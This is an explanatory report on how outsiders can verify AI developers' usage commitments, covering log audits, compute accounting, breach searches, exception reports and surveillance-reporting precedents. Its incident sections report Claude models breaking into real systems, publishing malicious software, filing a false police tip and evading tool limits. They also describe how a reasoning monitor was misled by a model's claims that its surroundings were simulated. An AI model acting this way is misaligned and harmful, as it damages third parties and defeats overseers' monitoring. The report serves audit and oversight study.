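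The same model often answers the same request differently. Some of this variation is deliberate. The model adds random noise to its scores for the possible next tokens, then picks the token with the highest score. An auditor can reproduce the noise by using the same seed, the number that starts the random number generator.

The rest comes from rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on which other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt with no random noise gave 80 different outputs. Commercial services vary too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was sent the single letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities it returned fluctuated.

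Karvonen and colleagues developed a test that tolerates this rounding. For each possible token *i*, the auditor computes

z(*i*) = score(*i*) + temperature × noise(*i*)

where temperature is a setting that controls how random the output is. The auditor then subtracts z for the logged token from the highest z. If the logged token is the one that the auditor's copy would have picked, the difference is zero. Rounding produces occasional small differences, while a different model produces more and larger ones. The auditor averages the differences over many tokens and compares the result with the range from honest machines.

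With a shared seed, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The test could distinguish a model from a cheaper, compressed copy of itself almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It was less reliable at detecting some smaller changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, when one of the three models ran on a mixture of chip types. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the auditor's machine can process the finished answer all at once instead of writing it token by token.

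The models had 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models, but the method is available as open-source software. An outside auditor needs access to the model's weights, the seed and the full text of the request, so the auditor cannot re-run requests from a customer with zero data retention, because their text is not kept. A developer that keeps its weights secret would have to let the auditor work on a secured machine.

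Exact matching would be simpler, and it is becoming possible. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, have adopted modes that always give the same output for the same input, but these modes are slower. It proposes generating text at normal speed, then checking it and redoing any part that doesn't match. In *CoRun* (2026), each of three models produced the same tokens and probabilities for 32 prompts whether the prompts ran alone or in a batch, though each answer was at most eight tokens long.

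An auditor who had a mathematical proof that the computation was correct would not need to re-run any of it. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to produce such a proof for one token from a small model.

Checking a random sample of entries can catch widespread cheating but will probably miss a few false entries in a large record. If 1 percent of entries name the wrong model, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If only 100 entries in 100 million do, the chance is about 0.03 percent.

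A developer could also hide a session by running an innocent prompt through the genuine model and logging that exchange in its place. No re-run would catch this, because the genuine model produced the logged output and the re-run would match it.

### Compute accounting

A checker can look for unlogged use with evidence from outside the log, namely the developer's computing capacity. Every answer takes work by AI chips, and the developer has a limited number of them. In compute accounting, the checker adds up the work that the log explains and compares it with the total work the chips could have done. If little capacity is left over, there was little room for unlogged use.

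*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the basic equation for a cloud company to apply to each customer:

compute = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. The cloud company would then compare the total with the chip-hours it billed. Customers could get around a limit by splitting work between several cloud companies, so the proposal would probably need those companies to share information.

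Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the checker calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken. Suppose the invented developer has 1,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over 90 days they provide 2.16 million chip-hours. The logged sessions required 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If the checker assumes 25 percent utilization, each chip performs 9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so the logged sessions account for 2 million chip-hours and 160,000 remain unexplained.

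Those hours could have gone to a secret project, but if the chips' utilization averaged just over 23 percent, the logged sessions would account for all of them. Utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, and Baker and colleagues say there is no simple way to measure it from outside, even with sensors. They suggest estimating the work from the chips' power use, or checking whether the pattern of power use over time fits the declared work.

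*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations might have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. This matters less for usage commitments, because chips that are only answering requests don't normally repeat calculations in this way, according to Baker and colleagues.

*Mechanisms to Verify* rated the feasibility of compute accounting as medium and estimated that it could be ready in under a year. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the checker would need trustworthy meters, better models of how efficiently chips run, and a way to rule out hidden data centres.

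They also designed their methods to catch projects that use thousands of chips for months. The invented developer's 100 breaches would take about two chip-hours, too little to notice in a gap of 160,000 chip-hours. Compute accounting is more promising for a developer's internal use of its models, where there are no customer invoices to check the log against. An unlogged team of AI agents that ran for weeks on a tenth of the company's chips would leave a large gap.

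### Whether an entry is true and the use was allowed

A log can preserve a false statement. Crosby and Wallach accept that someone could put garbage into their log, and promise only that nobody can later hide or change it unnoticed. Beshane's prototype doesn't check the user identity, model name or time supplied by the calling software. If an employee writes that a customer's drivers agreed to be tracked, the Merkle tree proves that the statement hasn't changed since, but the drivers may never have been asked.

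A tamper-evident log can help show whether a use was permitted if the developer also logs its approvals. Suppose a customer tracks a driver on 3 May, and the developer later produces an approval dated 1 May. If outsiders hold the log's root from 2 May, they can ask for proof that the approval was already under it, which the developer can't give if it wrote the approval later. But a genuine approval from 1 May might be worded only as "fleet management", and someone would still have to decide whether that covers following a driver home on a Sunday.

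## Searching the records for breaches

A developer with a complete and unaltered log still has to find the sessions that broke its rules. Nobody can read 100 million transcripts, so large searches usually run in stages. A fast classifier that costs little to run scans every session and flags those that look suspicious. A slower but more capable AI model rereads the flagged sessions, and people judge the ones it doesn't rule out. Every stage discards some sessions that did break the rules.

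### Rare breaches and false alarms

Suppose the invented developer, with its 100 breaches among 100 million sessions, has a classifier that catches 90 percent of breaches and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of other sessions. It would flag 90 breaches and about 100,000 innocent sessions, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be right. In general, the share of flags that are real breaches is

share = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

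where *p* is the share of all sessions that are breaches, *c* is the share of breaches that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of other sessions that it flags. With one breach in a million sessions, the result is 0.09 percent. If 1 percent of sessions were breaches, about 90 percent of the same classifier's flags would be right.

At ten minutes a session, reading every flagged transcript would take about 16,700 hours, which is full-time work for 37 people for the whole quarter. A second stage makes the job manageable, as in this example:

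| Stage | Breaches left | Other sessions left |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Classifier flags 90% of breaches and 0.1% of the rest | 90 | About 100,000 |
| Second AI model keeps 90% of those breaches and 1% of the rest | 81 | About 1,000 |
| People confirm 90% of those breaches and reject the rest | 73 | 0 |

Staff now have about 180 hours of reading, but the search has missed 27 breaches. The figures in the table also depend on the developer having the text of every session. If zero data retention and a cloud company that keeps its own logs leave the developer with the text of only 70 breaches, a weekly search would confirm about 51.

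Staff would also need the list of approved exceptions, so that they could clear any flagged sessions that those exceptions cover.

People who see many false alarms may also start to dismiss true ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related problem with checking the practice tasks on which the company trains its models. By spring 2026, problems in those tasks were outpacing the company's ability to filter or fix them, partly because a person had to rule on each task that the monitors flagged. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

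A developer can easily work out how many of its flags were right, since staff have looked at them, but it's much harder to learn how many breaches the classifier missed. In the example, the 10 missed breaches are among 99.9 million unflagged sessions. The practical test is to plant sessions that break the rules and count how many the search catches, although real offenders may disguise their actions better than the staff who write the test cases.

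### What a random sample can rule out

Random sampling doesn't depend on a classifier. If a share *p* of sessions are breaches and staff read *n* sessions picked at random, the chance that they see at least one breach is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one session in a million contains a breach, reviewers would have to read about 3 million randomly chosen sessions to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. An AI model could read that many transcripts, but the result would then depend on whether the model recognizes a breach.

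The same formula gives an upper limit when readers find no breaches in a sample of *n* sessions. With 95 percent confidence, the true share of breaches is at most about 3/*n*. If the invented developer reads 10,000 random sessions and finds no breaches, the share could still be as high as 0.03 percent, or 30,000 breaches in 100 million sessions. Finding none in a random sample of a million sessions lowers the limit to 300. These limits assume that the readers recognize every breach they see. If they recognize only half, the limits double.

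A developer can do better by sampling where breaches are likely. Suppose that 1 million of the sessions involve location data and that 90 of the 100 breaches are among them. Then about 33,000 random sessions from that group give a 95 percent chance of including a breach. But finding no breaches in that sample would provide no evidence about the other 99 million sessions.

Sampling by customer also helps if one customer commits many breaches. Say the developer has 10,000 customers, and one of them committed all 100 breaches over 1,000 sessions. If staff read 30 random sessions from each customer, they have a 96 percent chance of catching that customer, and they read 300,000 sessions instead of 3 million. It wouldn't help if 100 customers had each broken the rule once.

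### Anthropic's July search

In 2026, for example, Anthropic searched its own records from testing and training its models and found serious events that nobody had noticed at the time. Because of where they came from, these records can't show whether any customer broke the company's rules.

Anthropic began its July search of 141,006 test runs two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The search covered only hacking tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three break-ins, which involved six runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the partner that ran the test environments, and began contacting the three victims.

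The transcripts recorded what each model did and the reasoning it wrote along the way. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the sixth, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped once it concluded the company was real.

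All this was in the logs for weeks or months before anyone looked. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It hasn't said how large the sample was. If it was 10 percent, the chance of missing all six runs would have been 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. The company also had little reason to look for attacks on real systems, because it believed the tests had no internet access. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped expose the problem sooner.

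A search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude broke into real systems. btw.media, a technology news site, explains that these figures don't establish a rate of about one break-in per 47,000 tests, because the runs differed in model, configuration, date and opportunity, and four of the six harmful runs reached the same organization. It suggests asking instead which transcripts and network logs survived, what rules the search used to detect a problem, and what period it covered.

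A rate is more informative when it comes from similar tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on. That rate applies only to one model under those conditions.

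### The fourth incident and the search of 481 million transcripts

The July search missed a break-in. In a follow-up assessment on 9 September, Anthropic said it had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI system decides where to look, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering records for an outside review, and discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The earliest known break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, not three.

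The transcripts were not among the records Anthropic searched, so a better classifier would not have found them. An auditor who is told that a search covered every relevant record needs a way to check that the list of records is complete, such as comparing it with the test schedule or the bills for computing time.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched far more widely. The Next Web's headline credits this larger search with finding all four incidents, but they were already known when it began. It covered about 481 million transcripts, including everything from the Frontier Red Team, which tests the models for dangerous abilities, many tests unrelated to hacking, training runs, and the logs of subagents, which are AI agents that other agents put to work. The search had two stages:

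1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent of the total.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful test of the method, but four is a small number. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. The test is also weaker because Anthropic knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the search.

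The first stage had the advantage that a model that reaches the internet tends to leave web addresses in its transcript, which a simple program can find. A search for customers' breaches would often have no such marker to look for. For example, a request to work out when a woman leaves her house might not contain any word or number that distinguishes it from a request to plan a delivery.

The second stage can fail when an AI reviewer treats false statements in the records as true. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents that it disclosed in July. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, so the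 monitor concluded that no real harm was occurring. People who misuse a model can exploit the same weakness by typing an innocent explanation into the conversation.

### Two explanations from the same transcripts

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' behaviour matches their developers' intentions. The test instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, and in their written reasoning the models often described the real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were fake.

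In September, Anthropic still held that the break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. But it now also blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic conceded that its July account had been too confident, because that account relied only on the beliefs Claude had put into words.

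The transcripts fit both explanations because a model that honestly mistook the internet for a simulation and a model that talked itself into the idea could write the same sentences. To tell them apart, Anthropic had to experiment on the models. These were the main results for Mythos 5:

- Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1 percent.
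- They stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged this in up to about 88 percent of answers. Later in the run, the figure fell close to zero for a long stretch.
- They told the model that the people running the test would not read its answer. It then acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent otherwise.
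- They replayed part of the run with stronger evidence that the systems were real. At one point this raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from carrying out its original plan.

The first and last results are the strongest evidence against an honest mistake. The model could recognize each piece of evidence on its own, and doubts about whether the target was real barely changed what it did. Anthropic is more cautious about some of the other evidence. The wording of a question affected the model's answers, and tools that examine the model's internal workings gave only weak hints that its statements differed from its internal state. The company also relied heavily on AI graders to sort the results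 and could not check all of their decisions by hand. It found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model had stopped its attack when it realized the target was real. But when researchers replayed that run from various points in the experiments, the model continued the attack in most cases, so the good outcome may have been luck. A log of a single run can't show how often the same model would have acted differently.

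Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. This supports the view that the model misunderstood what it was permitted to do, but Anthropic still calls its conduct reckless because it rarely questioned its assumption.

The transcripts prove that the break-ins happened, whichever explanation is right, and the victims' systems could confirm it. But the remedy depends on the explanation. Closing the open connection would be enough if that was the only fault, but if the models are also reckless, the company has to change how it trains them. A log could likewise prove that a customer used a model to track a former partner without showing whether they knew that the rules forbade it. An auditor can't test that by replaying the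 customer from an earlier point with different evidence, as they could with a model.

### METR's review

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic says the agreement gives METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information with METR. The first term was eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December 2026.

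Anthropic found the fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR's review, before METR had reported anything. Preparing for an outside review forced the company to recheck which records it had.

How much the public learns from a review like this depends on its terms, which were very different in two other METR reviews of Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's own report to work from in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most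 informative, saying this evidence could help competitors.

METR was at least allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This lets readers distinguish a conclusion whose evidence was redacted from one that had no evidence. An outside report on the break-ins would be most useful if it also described which records METR searched and how it chose them, since the July search failed at that step.

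### The October report and the false police tip

The September search had found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described milder cases. Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data it was not supposed to have, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It said that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact", and it withheld the organizations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

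More details of one case became public because the police spoke about it. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up tasks and perform them on randomly chosen web pages. One was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a tip there suggesting it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

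The police record confirmed the event from outside the company but did not help anyone discover it. The police saw the tip as just more spam, and only Anthropic's transcript showed that an AI model had written it.

The police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). To judge that delay, a checker would need to know when Anthropic first found the tip. If finding it took most of the 81 days, the fault lies mainly with the search, but if staff found it early and waited, the fault lies with the reporting.

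Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that it had forbidden the model to log in, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A classifier that searched only for breaches of those instructions might well have missed the tip, a false witness statement, because they didn't mention lying to the police.

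Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and says access will stay off until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. An outsider could ask how Anthropic will test the monitoring, how many planted cases the monitoring must catch, and whether any of those cases will involve conduct that nobody thought to forbid.

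## Exception reports and what published counts can show

After searching its records, a developer can publish the results in an exception report. The count of breaches is only a minimum, but the count of approved exceptions can be exact, so a wrong figure there means that someone lost or hid an approval.

If a developer's exceptions rise from five to fifty, it has chosen to relax its rule for more customers, whereas the same rise in breaches may mean that customers are behaving worse or that the developer is searching better. A combined total would not show which had risen. A developer could also approve an embarrassing breach after the event and report it as an exception, so an exception should cover only what happens after it is approved.

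### Anthropic's exceptions for government customers

In 2024, Anthropic announced "a set of contractual exceptions" to its Usage Policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied. Anthropic limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a safety policy tier that excludes models it considers more dangerous, and committed to regularly evaluating its partnerships with the agencies.

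As of December 2025, Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* also included domestic surveillance among the bans that still applied. It listed what Anthropic considers before agreeing to an exception: whether the model suits the proposed use, the agency's legal authorities, the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, and the extent of independent and democratic oversight of the agency. An outsider could check some of these, such as the oversight, but only after learning which agency was involved.

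Under the policy in force since 12 November 2026, Anthropic judges whether the restrictions and safeguards in such a contract are adequate. The policy doesn't limit exceptions to foreign intelligence or to a tier of models, and it doesn't set an end date or require Anthropic to report how many exceptions it has granted.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a count of its exceptions, and some of what the public knows about them comes from the press. Gizmodo, citing the news site Semafor, reported that Anthropic's surveillance ban had frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. This suggests that those agencies had no exception for the work they had in mind, but it does not show which agencies did have one.

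Government records are unlikely to supply the missing information. US agencies publish an inventory of their AI uses, but *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites a report that the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department are exempt. Those are the agencies most likely to want an exception for foreign intelligence.

Private contracts make other developers' rules uncertain too. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that it was unclear how much developers' agreements with the companies that distribute their models changed the published policies.

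Anthropic also has two programs, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences, through which customers can apply for adjusted real-time safeguards. The programs don't change the rules these customers must follow. An exception report should list them on a separate line, because the adjusted safeguards are less likely to stop them if they break a rule.

### What developers publish now

In its first periodic report, Anthropic chose to publish the numbers of banned accounts, appeals, successful appeals, child-safety reports and government requests for data. The table shows the ban figures since then. They come from Anthropic (2025) for the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) for the first half of 2025, and two editions of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) for the rest.

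| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and Anthropic gives no reason alongside the figures. It might have had more users, more fake accounts or better detection. The share of appeals that succeeded also tripled, so either more of the bans were mistaken or reviewers became more lenient. That share can't be applied to all 11.4 million bans, because people who did nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal.

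Anthropic has also changed its description of what it counts. In August 2025 it described bans as a response to violations of its Usage Policy. By January 2026 the description also covered violations of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. Someone who logs in from an unsupported country may therefore count the same as someone who uses Claude to stalk a former partner. The total can show that Anthropic enforces its rules, but not how often people broke the rule against tracking others.

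The child-safety figures are more useful because they distinguish between detection methods. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching images against hashes of known abuse material, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material, and 193 concerned other offences, such as grooming. The remaining 254 are unexplained. Anthropic's figure for the previous half-year was 5,005, but it counted pieces of content, and one report can contain several, so readers can't tell how much of the apparent threefold rise is real.

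A legally required template can prevent such changes of unit. Anthropic must fill in standard templates for the features of Claude.ai that fall under the EU's Digital Services Act, and it published them alongside its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish half-yearly counts of government demands for user data, but these counts relate to promises about privacy rather than use. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) analyzes them.

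Developers also publish case studies of misuse. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) refers to cases from the previous month in which state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. A case study can show in detail that a breach happened and how the company responded. But the company chooses how many cases to write up.

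Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives a figure close to what an exception report should contain. The company analyzed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that about 0.002 percent contained requests that violated its election rules. Because this is a rate, readers can compare it with a later one even if Claude has more users by then. If it is a share of the whole sample, though, it represents only about five conversations. With so few, chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0006 to 0.005 percent, before allowing for any violations the analysis missed.

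Anthropic publishes more about its rules than most of its competitors. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 measures of openness. Anthropic was the only one to get full marks on the five measures about usage policies, where the average was 69 percent. One of the five is whether a company publishes statistics on enforcement. None covers how many customers have an exception, so a company can get full marks without publishing that number.

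### Reporting how well models follow their specifications

A developer can also report on how its model behaves, rather than how its customers do. A model specification, or spec, such as Claude's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, describes how a developer intends its model to behave. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, proposes that developers regularly report how closely their models follow their specs.

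Before release, the developer would publish a test result for every behaviour in the spec, or explain why it had not tested that behaviour. After release, it would regularly publish results from real use and explain how it measured them. It would also describe significant violations in one place, so readers could tell an isolated failure from a pattern. Chan also wants developers to describe their processes, including who is responsible for making the model follow the spec.

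Published test results could help verify a usage commitment. If a spec tells the model to refuse to track people, a report that it refused in 98 percent of tests is evidence about how well one safeguard works. But a customer can break the usage policy while the model follows its spec, for example by disguising the request.

Chan raises several objections to his own proposal. Outsiders could find it hard to verify the results, and developers could misreport them by mistake or to improve their reputations. The numbers could also be hard to interpret. A model that follows its spec 98 percent of the time may not be meaningfully better than one that does so 95 percent of the time, and a low score may only mean that the behaviour is hard to instil. Two developers may also use different tests to produce scores for what sounds like the same behaviour.

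Chan's most troubling objection is that reporting could make the specs worse. A developer under pressure to show good results could make a promise vaguer, or drop one it expected to break. He suggests developers could still work on difficult behaviours privately and announce them once they succeeded. That would help the model's users eventually, but until then outsiders would have no promise to check.

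The same pressure applies to usage policies, because the easiest way to reduce the number of breaches is to forbid less. A report should therefore list every change to the rules since the previous report.

### What a reader needs besides the total

Breach counts can be compared over time only if the definition of a breach stays the same. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy. The old version banned targeting voters on the basis of their individual profiles, and the new one has no such blanket ban, so the same campaign could have been a breach on 11 November and permitted the next day. Anthropic also moved rules on fake accounts from several sections into a new one, so a count by section would show an increase there even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

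The threshold for acting also affects published counts. Rijo found that Anthropic used to reserve the right to act if it learned of a violation, and can now act if it suspects one. Its list of responses now also includes warnings and limits on access. The lower threshold could raise the number of bans, while the milder responses could reduce it. Reporting confirmed and suspected breaches separately would avoid this problem.

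To interpret a count of breaches, the reader also needs to know how many sessions the developer handled and how many it could search. Fifty breaches in 100 million searched sessions is a lower rate than fifty in 1 million. For exceptions, the reader needs the number of sessions under each one, because a single exception might cover a dozen requests or a national police force.

Published counts should use categories that match the developer's commitments. An entry such as "Privacy violations: 51" could cover anything from stalking to copying a mailing list, so it can't be used to check a promise about tracking people. But very narrow categories could identify a customer or victim.

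An exception's end date shows whether it is a temporary departure from the rule or a permanent change to it. A developer that reports five exceptions every quarter might have exempted the same five customers for ten years or five new ones each quarter. If an exception has no end date, the reader should treat the published rule as no longer applying to that customer.

The report should also give the search method and the share of breaches it catches.

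### When reported breaches double

Suppose the invented developer reports 90 breaches of its tracking rule in one quarter and 180 in the next. All of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| More abuse | 100 breaches, of which the search catches 90% | 200 breaches, of which the search catches 90% |
| Better detection | 200 breaches, of which the search catches 45% | 200 breaches, of which the search catches 90% |
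| More use | 100 breaches in 100 million sessions; the search catches 90% | 200 breaches in 200 million sessions; the search catches 90% |

If the report gives the number of sessions, the reader can recognize the third case. To tell the other two apart, the reader can estimate the true number of breaches by dividing the reported number by the share of planted test sessions that the search caught. The estimate is 200 in both quarters if detection improved (90 ÷ 0.45 and 180 ÷ 0.9), but it doubles from 100 to 200 if abuse increased.

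The developer could also run the old search alongside the new one for a quarter. If the old search finds only 90 breaches in the second quarter's sessions, the rise came from better detection. If it finds 180, abuse has increased. This works even if the developer has already deleted the first quarter's transcripts.

If readers treat every rise in the number of reported exceptions as a failure, a developer has a reason not to improve its search for them. Publishing the catch rate, meaning the share of exceptions the search finds, lets the developer show when a higher count comes from better detection.

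### Hiding small numbers

Statistical agencies often withhold small counts because they could identify someone. A report might replace every number below ten with "fewer than 10". It may also have to hide some larger numbers, because if it gives a total of 51 breaches and categories of 30 and 18, readers can work out that the hidden third category contains 3.

With a threshold of ten, all five of the invented developer's exceptions would appear only as "fewer than 10". The number could rise from one to nine without any change in the published report.

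Differential privacy is a more sophisticated method that adds random noise to each figure. It guarantees that the published result would be almost as likely if any one person's record were missing. Formally, a method *M* provides this if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set of results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*]

A smaller value of the parameter ε (epsilon) gives people stronger protection. For a simple count, the usual method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution that has a sharp peak at zero and a scale of 1/ε. The typical error (the standard deviation) is then about 1.4/ε.

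With ε = 0.1, the typical error is about 14. An error that size would make no practical difference to a count of 11.4 million banned accounts. But if the true number of exceptions is five, the published figure has a 30 percent chance of being zero or less. The reader couldn't tell whether the developer had approved five exceptions, twenty or none.

A weaker setting of ε = 1 reduces the typical error in the total to 1.4, but it still fails for the categories. There the reader wants to know whether a single record is present, which the method is designed to hide. Suppose one of the five exceptions is for an intelligence agency. After rounding, the published figure for that category has a 30 percent chance of being zero or less. If there were no such exception, it would have a 30 percent chance of being one or more.

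Each new report also reduces the protection. If four quarterly reports on the same people each use ε = 0.1, the guarantee for the year weakens to ε = 0.4.

Adding noise makes sense for large counts about private individuals, such as how many users asked about a medical condition. Exceptions are granted to companies and agencies, which have a weaker claim to privacy, so a developer should normally publish their exact number. If even the existence of a contract is secret, the developer could give the exact count to an independent auditor and publish it after a delay.

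### Lessons from US surveillance reporting

US reporting on foreign-intelligence surveillance is the longest-running precedent for such counts. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect from American companies the messages of foreigners who are abroad, without a warrant for each target. The collection includes messages those foreigners exchange with Americans. The FBI can search part of it for a particular American, but only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. An improper search is the equivalent of an AI developer breaching a commitment.

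The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has published yearly statistics on this surveillance, starting with figures for 2013. For years they did not include the number of FBI searches about Americans, because Congress had exempted the FBI from reporting it. The first figures, published in 2022, showed fewer than 3.4 million searches in the year to November 2021, up from fewer than 1.3 million the year before. Most of the rise came from a few very large batches of searches, about 1.9 million in total, concerning potential victims of foreign hacking attempts against critical infrastructure.

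The next report introduced a method that counted each search term only once, however often the FBI used it. Under the old method, the total fell from about 3.4 million to 204,090, and under the new one from about 2.96 million to 119,383. Because the office published both sets of figures, readers could see that the change in method didn't explain the fall. The FBI had stopped including this data in searches by default and now required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches.

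The yearly totals showed how often the FBI searched, but not how often it broke the rules. Auditors checked compliance by reading samples of searches and the reasons for them. The FBI's internal auditors found that 82 percent of the searches they reviewed from the year to March 2021 followed the rules, compared with 96 percent of those they reviewed from after the reforms.

An April 2022 opinion by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the program, described more than 278,000 improper searches. The government released the opinion in May 2023. FBI staff had searched for 133 people arrested in connection with the protests and unrest after the killing of George Floyd, and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Reviewers concluded that only eight of the donors' identifiers had enough ties to foreign influence activities to justify a search.

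The court had also found that the government's accounts of its surveillance were wrong. In 2011 it learned that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, an estimate based on a manual review of a random sample of about 50,000 transactions. The judge wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major collection program. In 2017 the court reported that NSA analysts had made forbidden searches about Americans much more often than the government had told it.

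The yearly statistics were still useful because they showed the scale of the FBI's searches and let outsiders follow the effect of the reforms. But the worst abuses became public only because auditors could read individual searches, and a court could demand explanations and later publish what it had learned. An AI developer's exception report would be weaker evidence unless auditors had similar access. They would also need a record of why each customer wanted the information, which AI logs usually lack.

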